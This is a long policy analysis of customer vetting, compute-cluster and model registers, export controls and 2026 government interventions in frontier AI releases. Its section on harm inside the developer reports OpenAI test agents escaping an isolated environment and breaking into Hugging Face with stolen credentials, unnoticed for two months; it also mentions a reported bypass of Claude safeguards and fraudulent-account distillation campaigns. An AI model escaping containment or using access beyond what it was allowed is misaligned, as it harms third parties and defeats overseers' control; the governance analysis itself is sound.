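*The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The average gap was similar to the difference in performance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, so the delay may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. A developer that refuses someone a capability may still delay that person by months.

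Customer checks could still cover some people who use open-weight models, because cloud companies also sell access to these models. The checks can miss people who download the weights and run them on their own machines. A server with eight H100s is enough for many models. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 127,000, roughly 1% of the limit in the remote-access rule. The owner has no API account and may not rent any compute, and the server is far too small to appear in a register of clusters.

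Renting more chips makes a user easier to notice. Someone who rented 5,000 chips to run thousands of copies of a model would be a large cloud customer, though the provider would not know which model they were running or what the copies were doing.

If a model register required developers to file before release, officials would learn that a powerful model was about to become public and could test it or warn the people who maintain vulnerable software. But they would have no record of who downloaded it later. An American register might also miss many of the most important models. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) points out that Chinese developers publish some models that are almost as good as the leading American ones.

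### Small biological models

Egan and Heim's scheme leaves out small models, for which they cite a 2022 paper by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues on the dual use of AI for drug discovery. McKernon and colleagues and President Biden's executive order both used a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biology, which may take little hardware to reach. At 40% of full speed, 758 H100s could perform that many operations in four days, so a company could train the model without ever exceeding the limit in the remote-access rule. A single server with eight H100s could do it in a year. The same server could train a model that took a tenth as much compute, and so fell below even this threshold, in about five weeks.

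A cloud company cannot solve this by vetting smaller customers, because a biology laboratory and a video game company may rent the same eight chips. A model register with a separate condition for high-risk data could distinguish the two, at least for models trained with more than 10^23 operations.

The developer can also vet the model's users, but only while it keeps the weights private. If it publishes them, officials could at least learn from a model register that the model exists and who made it.

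### Harm inside the developer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its most capable models could exploit computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards because they were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. The models' agents found a way onto the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not learn until the following week that OpenAI was responsible. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI had recently released one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was still testing the other, more capable one internally.

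OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and stronger controls on its agents (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

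No outside customer took part in this attack. OpenAI's cloud suppliers knew who was renting their machines, and a check on API users would have been irrelevant because OpenAI was running the models itself. A cloud company could in principle have stopped the agents, and Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might disable AI systems that spread like a computer worm. But from the outside, a large security test and a large attack may both look like many copies of a model running.

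McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register models before public release, so their registry would have included GPT-5.6 Sol but perhaps not the more capable internal model. Under BIS's 2024 proposal, OpenAI would have had to notify the agency of both models if each took more than 10^26 operations to train. BIS would also have asked for the results of any tests of the models' ability to find software flaws, so officials could have known that OpenAI had an unreleased model that was good at hacking.

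Officials would still not have known about the escape, because OpenAI did not know about it and so could not have reported it. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that nobody realised the agents had been breaking into other systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had noticed, a quarterly filing might have reached officials weeks too late.

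A duty to report incidents promptly would fit this case better than either instrument. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told the newspaper that such reports were still voluntary and should be mandatory. California's SB 53 does require frontier developers to report serious incidents, but there is no general federal duty. Officials could use a register to find out which developers and models such a duty applies to, and whom to call.

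### The seven cases compared

| Case | Vetting of chip buyers | Vetting of compute renters | Vetting of API users | Register of clusters | Register of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with its own cluster | Only for exported chips | No, unless in-house use counts | No | Yes | Yes, above the threshold |
| Known laboratory that rents | Adds little | Total use, but the identity is no secret | No | Names the owner, not the tenant | Yes |
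| Foreign laboratory that rents abroad | Yes, for listed countries | Yes, where the operator must check | No | Only the host country's register, without the tenant | Only if a country's law covers the developer |
| Criminal with an API account | No | No | Partly, with monitoring | No | No |
| Open-weight model on private machines | No | Only heavy use of rented chips | No | No | The model, but not its users |
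| Small biological model | No | No | Its users, if the developer keeps the weights | No | Yes, with a lower threshold for biology |
| Harm inside the developer | No | Unlikely | No | Only the computing power available | The model, if the duty starts before release, but not the accident |

Customer vetting detects the most when the risk depends on who the customer is, such as a military supplier or a thief. Registration is more useful for revealing what a well-known company has built. Both miss almost all risks from private users of open weights.

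### More inference

Most registers count only the operations used to train a model, but a growing share of computing happens after training. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Over the same period, the share it used to serve users rose to about half, so its computing for inference probably grew even faster than the total.

Inference compute determines how many copies of a model can work at once. IBTimes UK reports that California's complaint alleges about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A model's register entry would be the same whether its developer ran seven agents or 7,000, because the training compute does not change.

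Measures of capacity, such as the 2024 cluster threshold and the limit in the remote-access rule, do not have this problem. Cloud companies could also count inference, since they bill for it by the chip-hour. But choosing a threshold is difficult, because one low enough to catch a few thousand dangerous agents would also catch a popular chatbot or a company that uses AI to answer customer emails.

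### Training across several sites

Rules based on clusters also assume that officials can tell where one cluster ends and another begins, which is becoming harder. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry, citing Google's sites around Omaha and Columbus.

Epoch AI's estimates for three of the sites near Omaha show how much the definition matters. In mid-2026 Google's data centre in Papillion had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, its Omaha site about 140,000 and one in Council Bluffs about 160,000. If officials counted each site separately, Papillion would be below the 10^20 threshold. As a single cluster, the three would have the computing power of about 380,000 H100s and could perform 10^26 operations in just under eight days at 40% of full speed.

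BIS's 2024 proposal would have counted data centres together if the links between them carried more than 300 gigabits a second. The remote-access rule also counts linked data centres together, but only if they work as one pool, whatever the speed of their links. This test is vaguer but may stay useful for longer, because developers have good reason to find ways of training over slower connections. If they succeed, they could train one model on several clusters that the 2024 proposal would have treated as separate.

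Customer checks can also miss a training run that is split among several providers, as Egan and Heim foresaw. A developer that divided 10^26 operations equally among five providers would use only 2 × 10^25 at each. A model register avoids this problem because the developer adds up the operations for the whole run, wherever the chips are.

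## How each holds up when people conceal or do not file

The seven cases assumed that customers tell the truth and developers file on time. Plenty of evidence now exists about customers who lie to AI companies, most of it from model APIs. Registers of AI models are too new to have produced much evidence, so the evidence on registration comes mainly from older registers of companies and their owners.

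Customer checks can fail because the supplier does not find out who the customer is, and better identity checks solve that problem. They do not help when the supplier knows who the customer is and serves it anyway because the rules allow it.

### Fraudulent accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting around its ban on Chinese customers and using Claude to train their own models. The company counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. The laboratories got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

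The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which would not look strange for a busy programmer. The campaigns stood out only when Anthropic compared accounts and found similar prompts arriving tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same few skills. Anthropic's account checks had let these customers in. It identified them later from their activity, by matching data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and by comparing the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's published product plans.

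In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of deliberate campaigns to extract the abilities of American models, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* reports that the memo mentions coordinated use of proxy accounts. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

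Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the February total for all three laboratories. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to another group. In June, Anthropic had told Congress that Alibaba was behind 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The two counts may cover different periods, or Anthropic may have found more as it investigated. Outsiders cannot check, because the logs are private. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

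These campaigns do not show what strict identity checks could achieve. Anthropic began checking IDs only after the February disclosure. Alibaba's campaign came later, but Anthropic still checks only some accounts, such as those that show signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve. A network of 20,000 accounts would be far more expensive to run if every account required a different person with a genuine ID.

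Even universal checks would miss some of what Anthropic found. For about three weeks, criminals used an API key stolen from one company to attack others. Another account relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic would have learned little about that customer from the account holder's name.

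Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It needed no account to do this, so Anthropic had no customer to check.

### What reduced the copying

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Much of the reduction came from protecting Claude's reasoning, the text it produces before answering, which is valuable for training other models. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts the system's false positive rate below 0.1%. Identity checks may have contributed,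 but the company mainly credits measures that work regardless of who the customer is.

There are signs that the measures hurt. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that one of its sources partly blamed them for the delay of the next flagship model from Z.AI, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu.

Some of the copying may have moved to OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays anonymous claims that Chinese laboratories turned to the company because its defences were looser. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July. It reported related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. By then, OpenAI had been verifying organisations for more than a year, though only for certain models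 and features.

### Customers the rules allowed

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying advanced AI to companies in Singapore owned by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* explains that the sales were legal because US rules restricted direct access to a few frontier models but did not generally ban Chinese-owned companies from using American AI.

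No identity check failed in these sales. OpenAI and Google confirmed them, and OpenAI defended its policy to the newspaper, saying that nationality alone should not decide access. A stricter check would have identified the same buyers and allowed the same sales. Preventing them would require a different rule about who may buy, such as Anthropic's ban on companies that Chinese groups control.

Knowing the customers was still useful. In June, OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and reported the activity to the US government, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. A company that knows which of its accounts belong to one group can close them together instead of tracking them down one at a time.

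Anthropic's ban gives Chinese companies a reason to hide their identities. If Anthropic's account is right, Alibaba used thousands of false identities to reach Claude while its Singapore subsidiary could buy from OpenAI openly. This suggests that a supplier needs stronger checks to enforce a ban than to keep track of customers it is willing to serve. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that its restrictions are hard to enforce. The comparison does not show which policy is better, because OpenAI's more open policy did not prevent suspected distillation either.

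### Shenzhen University and Johor

The best-known early case of Chinese access to restricted chips through the cloud also involved a gap in US export rules, which barred exporters from shipping the chips to China but did not bar renting access to them. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 procurement documents in public Chinese databases and found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. A Chinese intermediary arranged the account.

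The university did not hide the purchase, and renting the chips was legal at the time. Amazon said it complied with US law. It may have known only the intermediary and so failed to identify the university, but identifying the university would not have obliged it to refuse.

The purchase was also small. At Amazon's list price at the time, roughly $98 an hour for a server with eight H100s, $28,000 paid for about 12 days on one server. Running at 40% of full speed, the server could perform about 3 × 10^21 operations in that time. Training GPT-4 took several thousand times as many. Neither Egan and Heim's scheme nor the November 2026 remote-access rule would have applied to this customer. To stop purchases like this one, a government would have to vet customers who spend only tens of thousands of dollars.

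A later case in Malaysia is closer to what the remote-access rule is meant to catch. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor. Knowing who owned the building would not have revealed Alibaba's involvement, and the operator's customer records would have helped only if they showed whom Speedmatrix worked for.

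The rule still appears to matter to companies that depend on foreign data centres. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the usual six months between its major releases could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. If Moonshot could easily rent the same chips under another name, it would have less reason to expect such a delay.

### Finding the owner of a shell company

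Egan and Heim counted on a new US register of beneficial owners to help expose shell companies. Congress had created the register in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, and companies began filing in January 2024.

In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. The requirement now applies only to companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state, and they do not have to name American owners. If a Chinese group rents chips in Texas through a company it formed in Delaware, the federal ownership register will contain nothing about the owner, whereas a company formed in Singapore and registered in Texas would have to file.

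Cloud companies could not have searched the full register anyway, because Congress opened it only to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to banks. The register could have helped with the government spot checks that Egan and Heim wanted, but cloud companies would still have had to rely on the customer's own documents and whatever they could find in foreign registers.

The remote-access rule requires more of suppliers than this register can now support. Most American companies have no federal ownership record to compare with a customer's answer.

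### Registers that nobody checked

Registration is vulnerable to false filings as well as missing ones. The British company register shows how unreliable entries can become when officials accept whatever people send. Until March 2024, Companies House, which runs the register, had little power to question a filing that was complete and in the right form.

In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analysed the register's data on beneficial owners. It found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old, including one not yet born, and five people who supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies. That year a court convicted Kevin Brewer, a businessman who had registered companies in politicians' names without their knowledge, in the first successful prosecution for false filings of this kind. Brewer had done it to show that the register was weak, and had then told the politicians.

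Global Witness found the errors because anyone could download the data. Outsiders would not be able to check most AI registers this way. The 2024 BIS proposal and the model registry that McKernon and colleagues designed would both keep most entries confidential, for good reasons, so officials would have to find the false ones themselves. They would have far less to check, though, because only a handful of companies would have to file, whereas Britain's register covers more than five million.

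Britain responded by adding customer checks to its company register. Companies House can now query and reject filings, and since November 2025 it has required new directors to prove their identity, with a transition period for existing ones. These checks should stop people from listing infants as owners or inventing directors. They cannot establish whether a real director has reported the true owner or, in an AI register, the true size of a training run.

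#### Missing AI filings

China has the most experience with compulsory filings for AI services. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the national filing procedure. In June the country's internet regulator said that the first stage of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other products. The campaign targeted missing filings, but it also covered products such as apps that undress people in photographs, so the total does not measure how many services had failed to file. It still suggests that many small providers ignored the rules until the regulator began enforcing them. The regulator could find these providers because, unlike a laboratory that trains a model for its own use, they advertised to the public.

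The European Commission's power to fine developers that do not notify it is only a few months old, so there is little enforcement to learn from. Outsiders can identify some of the models that developers should report. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that were, by its estimates, above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Such estimates can show that a leading model is far above the threshold, but they are much less reliable for a model near it because many developers keep the necessary figures secret.

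Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish audits of certain automated hiring tools, but it leaves them to decide whether the rule applies to them. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that gives its software little weight in hiring decisions does not have to publish anything. An AI registry has the same weakness if only the developer knows how much compute it used, because a missing entry could mean either that the model was too small to register or that the developer concealed it.

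### Can anyone hide a large cluster?

Concealing a training run is much easier than concealing the machines. A cluster at the proposed American threshold would draw about 87 megawatts, roughly the average electricity demand of 70,000 American homes. A utility has to supply that power, or the owner has to generate it on site. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which the owner has to remove.

Even campaigners with a small budget can check some of an owner's claims about such a site. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis from the air and counted 35 gas turbines. The company had applied for permits for 15, and the city's mayor had said that only 15 were running. The group then took thermal images, which showed that 33 of the turbines were hot.

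Satellite and thermal images show the size of a site and roughly how much power it uses, but they do not identify the chips. A bitcoin mine or a centre of ordinary servers can use just as much electricity. Epoch AI's survey, which also uses permits and company announcements, misses more than half of the world's AI computing power, though many of the missing sites are probably just small or poorly documented. In a country with a registration duty, officials could also ask the utility who the customer is and send an inspector.

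Chip sales records offer another check, but they do not show where chips go after buyers resell or smuggle them. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they would exceed the American cluster threshold. The seller's records would still list the first buyer, so officials could ask that buyer to produce the chips, but they could not find the cluster from the records.

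An American company would find it very hard to hide a frontier-scale cluster from its own government for long. Outsiders can also find clusters of that size in China, as Epoch AI did with Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but the United States cannot make the owners register them. Small clusters are easy to overlook anywhere. A server with eight H100s, enough to train a small biological model, draws about 7 kilowatts, as much as six American homes.

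### What the other instrument would have caught

Most of the failures in customer vetting would not have shown up in a register of models or clusters, but customer records could expose several kinds of false or missing filings.

| Failure | Would the other instrument have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Chinese laboratories use Claude through fraudulent accounts | No. An American register would not cover their models, and a cluster entry does not list API users |
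| Singapore subsidiaries buy from OpenAI and Google | No. The suppliers already knew who they were |
| Shenzhen University rents a few H100s | No. The customer is far too small, and a cluster entry would name only Amazon |
| One company runs chips in Johor for another | Partly. A Malaysian cluster register would show where to ask, but not the hidden customer |
| A developer gives a false name or owner | Often. A supplier that checks documents may notice, unless it relies on the same false papers |
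| A developer rents chips and does not report a large training run | Often. The cloud company's bills show the total use, and its staff can ask for an explanation |
| A developer hides a training run on its own cluster | No. It has no outside compute provider |
| An owner does not register a large cluster | Partly. The chip seller's records show who bought the chips, but not where they are now |

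Customer checks support registration more than the reverse because the cloud company has its own evidence of what happened. A register would not list a thief with a stolen API key or the owner of a shell company, so it provides no comparable evidence about them. For developers that train on their own machines, outside evidence has to come from chip sellers, utilities and inspectors instead.

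## What governments can do with the information, and under what law

A government's power to act on information from customer checks or registers depends on the law under which it collected the information. If a customer file shows that a company renting chips is a front for a foreign army, the fairly obvious next step is to stop the supply. If a register shows that a developer is about to train an unusually large model, there may be no next step, because planning a large model breaks no rule.

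| Power | US export controls, used for vetting | Defense Production Act, used for the 2024 reporting proposal | EU AI Act, after notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or cut off a customer | Yes, by denying a licence for chips that go abroad | No | No, though the Commission can restrict the model itself |
| Question the company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect | Exporters' records, and sites abroad if the host country agrees | Books, records and premises | The model, including its source code |
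| Demand tests | Only as a condition of a licence | No, only the results of tests already run | Yes |
| Stop a release | Tried in June 2026, on disputed authority | No | Yes, within the EU |

### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency investigate, regulate or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers relies on it, as did the customer-vetting part of Executive Order 14110. The January 2024 cloud proposal left out American customers because there is normally no foreign interest to regulate when a start-up in Ohio rents chips from a company in Seattle.

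IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials", under a provision called the Berman Amendment. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, says the amendment arguably protects a model and its answers. Raw computing power would be harder to describe as information, so the amendment is a bigger obstacle to cutting off API users than to cutting off cloud customers.

The Defense Production Act does apply to Americans. It lets the government demand reports from companies and inspect their books and premises. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. But the part of the Act that BIS relied on in 2024 covers only information gathering, so BIS could not have used it to halt a training run it found alarming.

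Critics, many of them Republicans in Congress and state government, disputed BIS's authority even to ask the questions. They argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for the armed forces, and that Biden was using it to supervise a commercial industry in peacetime. BIS could reply that it had surveyed other industries under the same power for decades. No court seems to have ruled on the dispute before Trump revoked the order.

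Neither law clearly lets the government require cloud companies to vet their American customers and turn some of them away. The government would probably need a new statute to do that.

### Export controls and rented computing

Export controls give the government much stronger powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuse a licence, and it exempts most decisions under the Act from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. But the Act covers exports, and BIS long held that renting out computing capacity is not an export.

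BIS gave that advice in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access as well as exports, reexports and transfers. BIS could then require licences for remote access and punish violations.

The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026), and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators in February to prioritize the bill. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, supports the idea but finds the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its remote-access rule in November and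 will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

#### Did the November rule need the bill?

Those who doubt BIS's authority can point out that, as WilmerHale note, the agency itself lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. The Senate sponsors took the same view. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) states that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access.

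The best defence of the rule is that it controls chips, not the service. The seller's licence depends on how the data centre will use the chips, and BIS has long restricted exports based on their end use. This defence is strong for a new shipment to Malaysia but weaker for an operator that bought its chips lawfully in 2024 and takes on a Chinese customer in 2027, since no chip crosses a border or changes hands. BIS treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", which its regulations already define to include a change in end use.

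The 90-day deadline for data centres that already serve such customers may be the weakest part. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition would require those operators to get a licence. An operator could challenge the deadline in court, but one that hopes to buy more American chips has good reason to apply instead.

The bill would matter most inside the United States, where there is no export for BIS to control. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented computing supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute, and warns that the November rule could move those customers from data centres in Johor to data centres in the suburbs of Washington. The bill would let BIS require a licence when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, but not when an American customer does.

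### June 2026

While Congress considered that bill, the Trump administration intervened directly in the release of two companies' models. It had no statutory register of models to work from.

#### The executive order of 2 June

In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government should review new AI models before release, as it does drugs. The president was due to sign an order that month but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, technology leaders had objected that the order would slow American developers, and some feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later, the president signed a milder version that gave the government less time for its review than the 90 days in the draft.

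*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which is Executive Order 14409, directs the security agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. Those partners get the model before the public does, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

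The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Just Security argues that the order invokes no statute that could support a compulsory permit anyway, and that the courts would quickly block one.

#### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

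The letter followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Rasser writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and that its chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. The two sides disagree about how serious the discovery was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

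The directive targeted foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that it did so because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. This is the clearest example so far of a missing customer record limiting what a government could do. If Anthropic had known its users' nationality and residence, it could have kept serving Americans. A passport check would not quite have been enough, because the rule exempts foreigners with permanent residence in the United States, which their passports do not show.

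#### Is using a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence. BIS often uses these notices for chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the method is not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

The restriction's legal basis was odd in places. Harvard Law Review reports that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology.

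It is harder to say whether a customer who types a question receives an export at all. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Someone who uses Claude through an API sees neither the weights nor the source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The weights would fit the law best, as Rozenshtein says, but they stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

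The government could argue that access to a model allows distillation, which might amount to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review answers that a skilled engineer can work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein raises the other possibility, that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain what someone needs to build a cyber weapon. This argument is more convincing, but it would justify blocking only those answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute.

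On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing among other things that Congress must clearly authorise a step this important. The same argument had helped to defeat Trump's emergency tariffs in the Supreme Court in February. A week later the government withdrew the directive. A letter of 30 June told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In late July Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled.

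#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to restrict the launch to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before release.

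OpenAI agreed and on 26 June gave access to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each participant, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. If Axios is right, officials were directly vetting a developer's customers, which none of the formal US schemes for API access provides for.

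OpenAI called its decision voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position (Fortune, 2026). But in a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, it said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend networks. The White House cleared the model after further tests, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives Thursday, 9 July, as the date for general release.

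#### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it excludes open-weight models and covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, developers must limit their own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release, so the government may learn little about what a developer is training or using in-house.

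In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could still write that the framework was not public.

### Two readings of June

The events can support the view that a register is unnecessary. Officials already knew which companies had the most capable models, because these companies announce their models and let government experts test them before release. The decisive information in June was a competitor and supplier's report of a newly discovered weakness, which no quarterly filing would have contained. The government went from a private warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day.

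This works for a handful of American companies that talk to the White House regularly, but it would not work for a developer unknown to the government or one that does not disclose a model it uses only in-house. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part in the voluntary review or if the agencies define covered models narrowly.

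The other reading is that officials had plenty of power in practice but no public rules for using it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion from the other side of American politics. The Center worries that a president could delay one company's model while favouring a competitor, or give a political ally early access. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants disclosure and court review.

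De Mooy lists what a proper process would need, including public criteria for which models it covers, a fixed time limit after which the developer may release the model, written reasons and a right of appeal. Anthropic had none of these. OpenAI did not have them either, and because it agreed to the request there was no order for a court to examine. The threat has not gone away. Emil Michael, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*

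The critics are right that rules were missing, but a register alone would not have supplied them. BIS's 2024 proposal would have collected test results without stating which results justify withdrawing a model. Rasser distinguishes between creating a body that can evaluate models and giving someone the authority to act on its findings. A register mainly helps with evaluation. In June, officials with recent test results for Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could have checked Anthropic's claim that both models found the same flaws, but they would still have needed a statute specifying what to do if the claim was false.

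### What the European Commission can do

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission and gives it powers to follow up. Officials can demand documents and, if these do not settle the matter, evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can ask for access through an API or for the source code. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a risk.

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and developers can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. These powers cover most of what De Mooy asks for, but the Act sets no threshold of hacking ability above which the Commission can order a model's withdrawal.

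The Commission can also learn of accidents. OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

The Commission has had these powers for only a few months and has not yet shown that it would take a leading American model off the European market, or how quickly it could. The American directive took effect within hours, while a European evaluation that allows the developer to respond would probably take weeks or months, which is too long if a model is already helping people attack hospitals.

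### Staff and expertise

A register of the largest developers needs few people to run, since 15 companies filing every quarter would send officials only 60 filings a year. But judging what the filings contain takes specialists in machine learning, hacking and biology, and secure computers on which they can test models.

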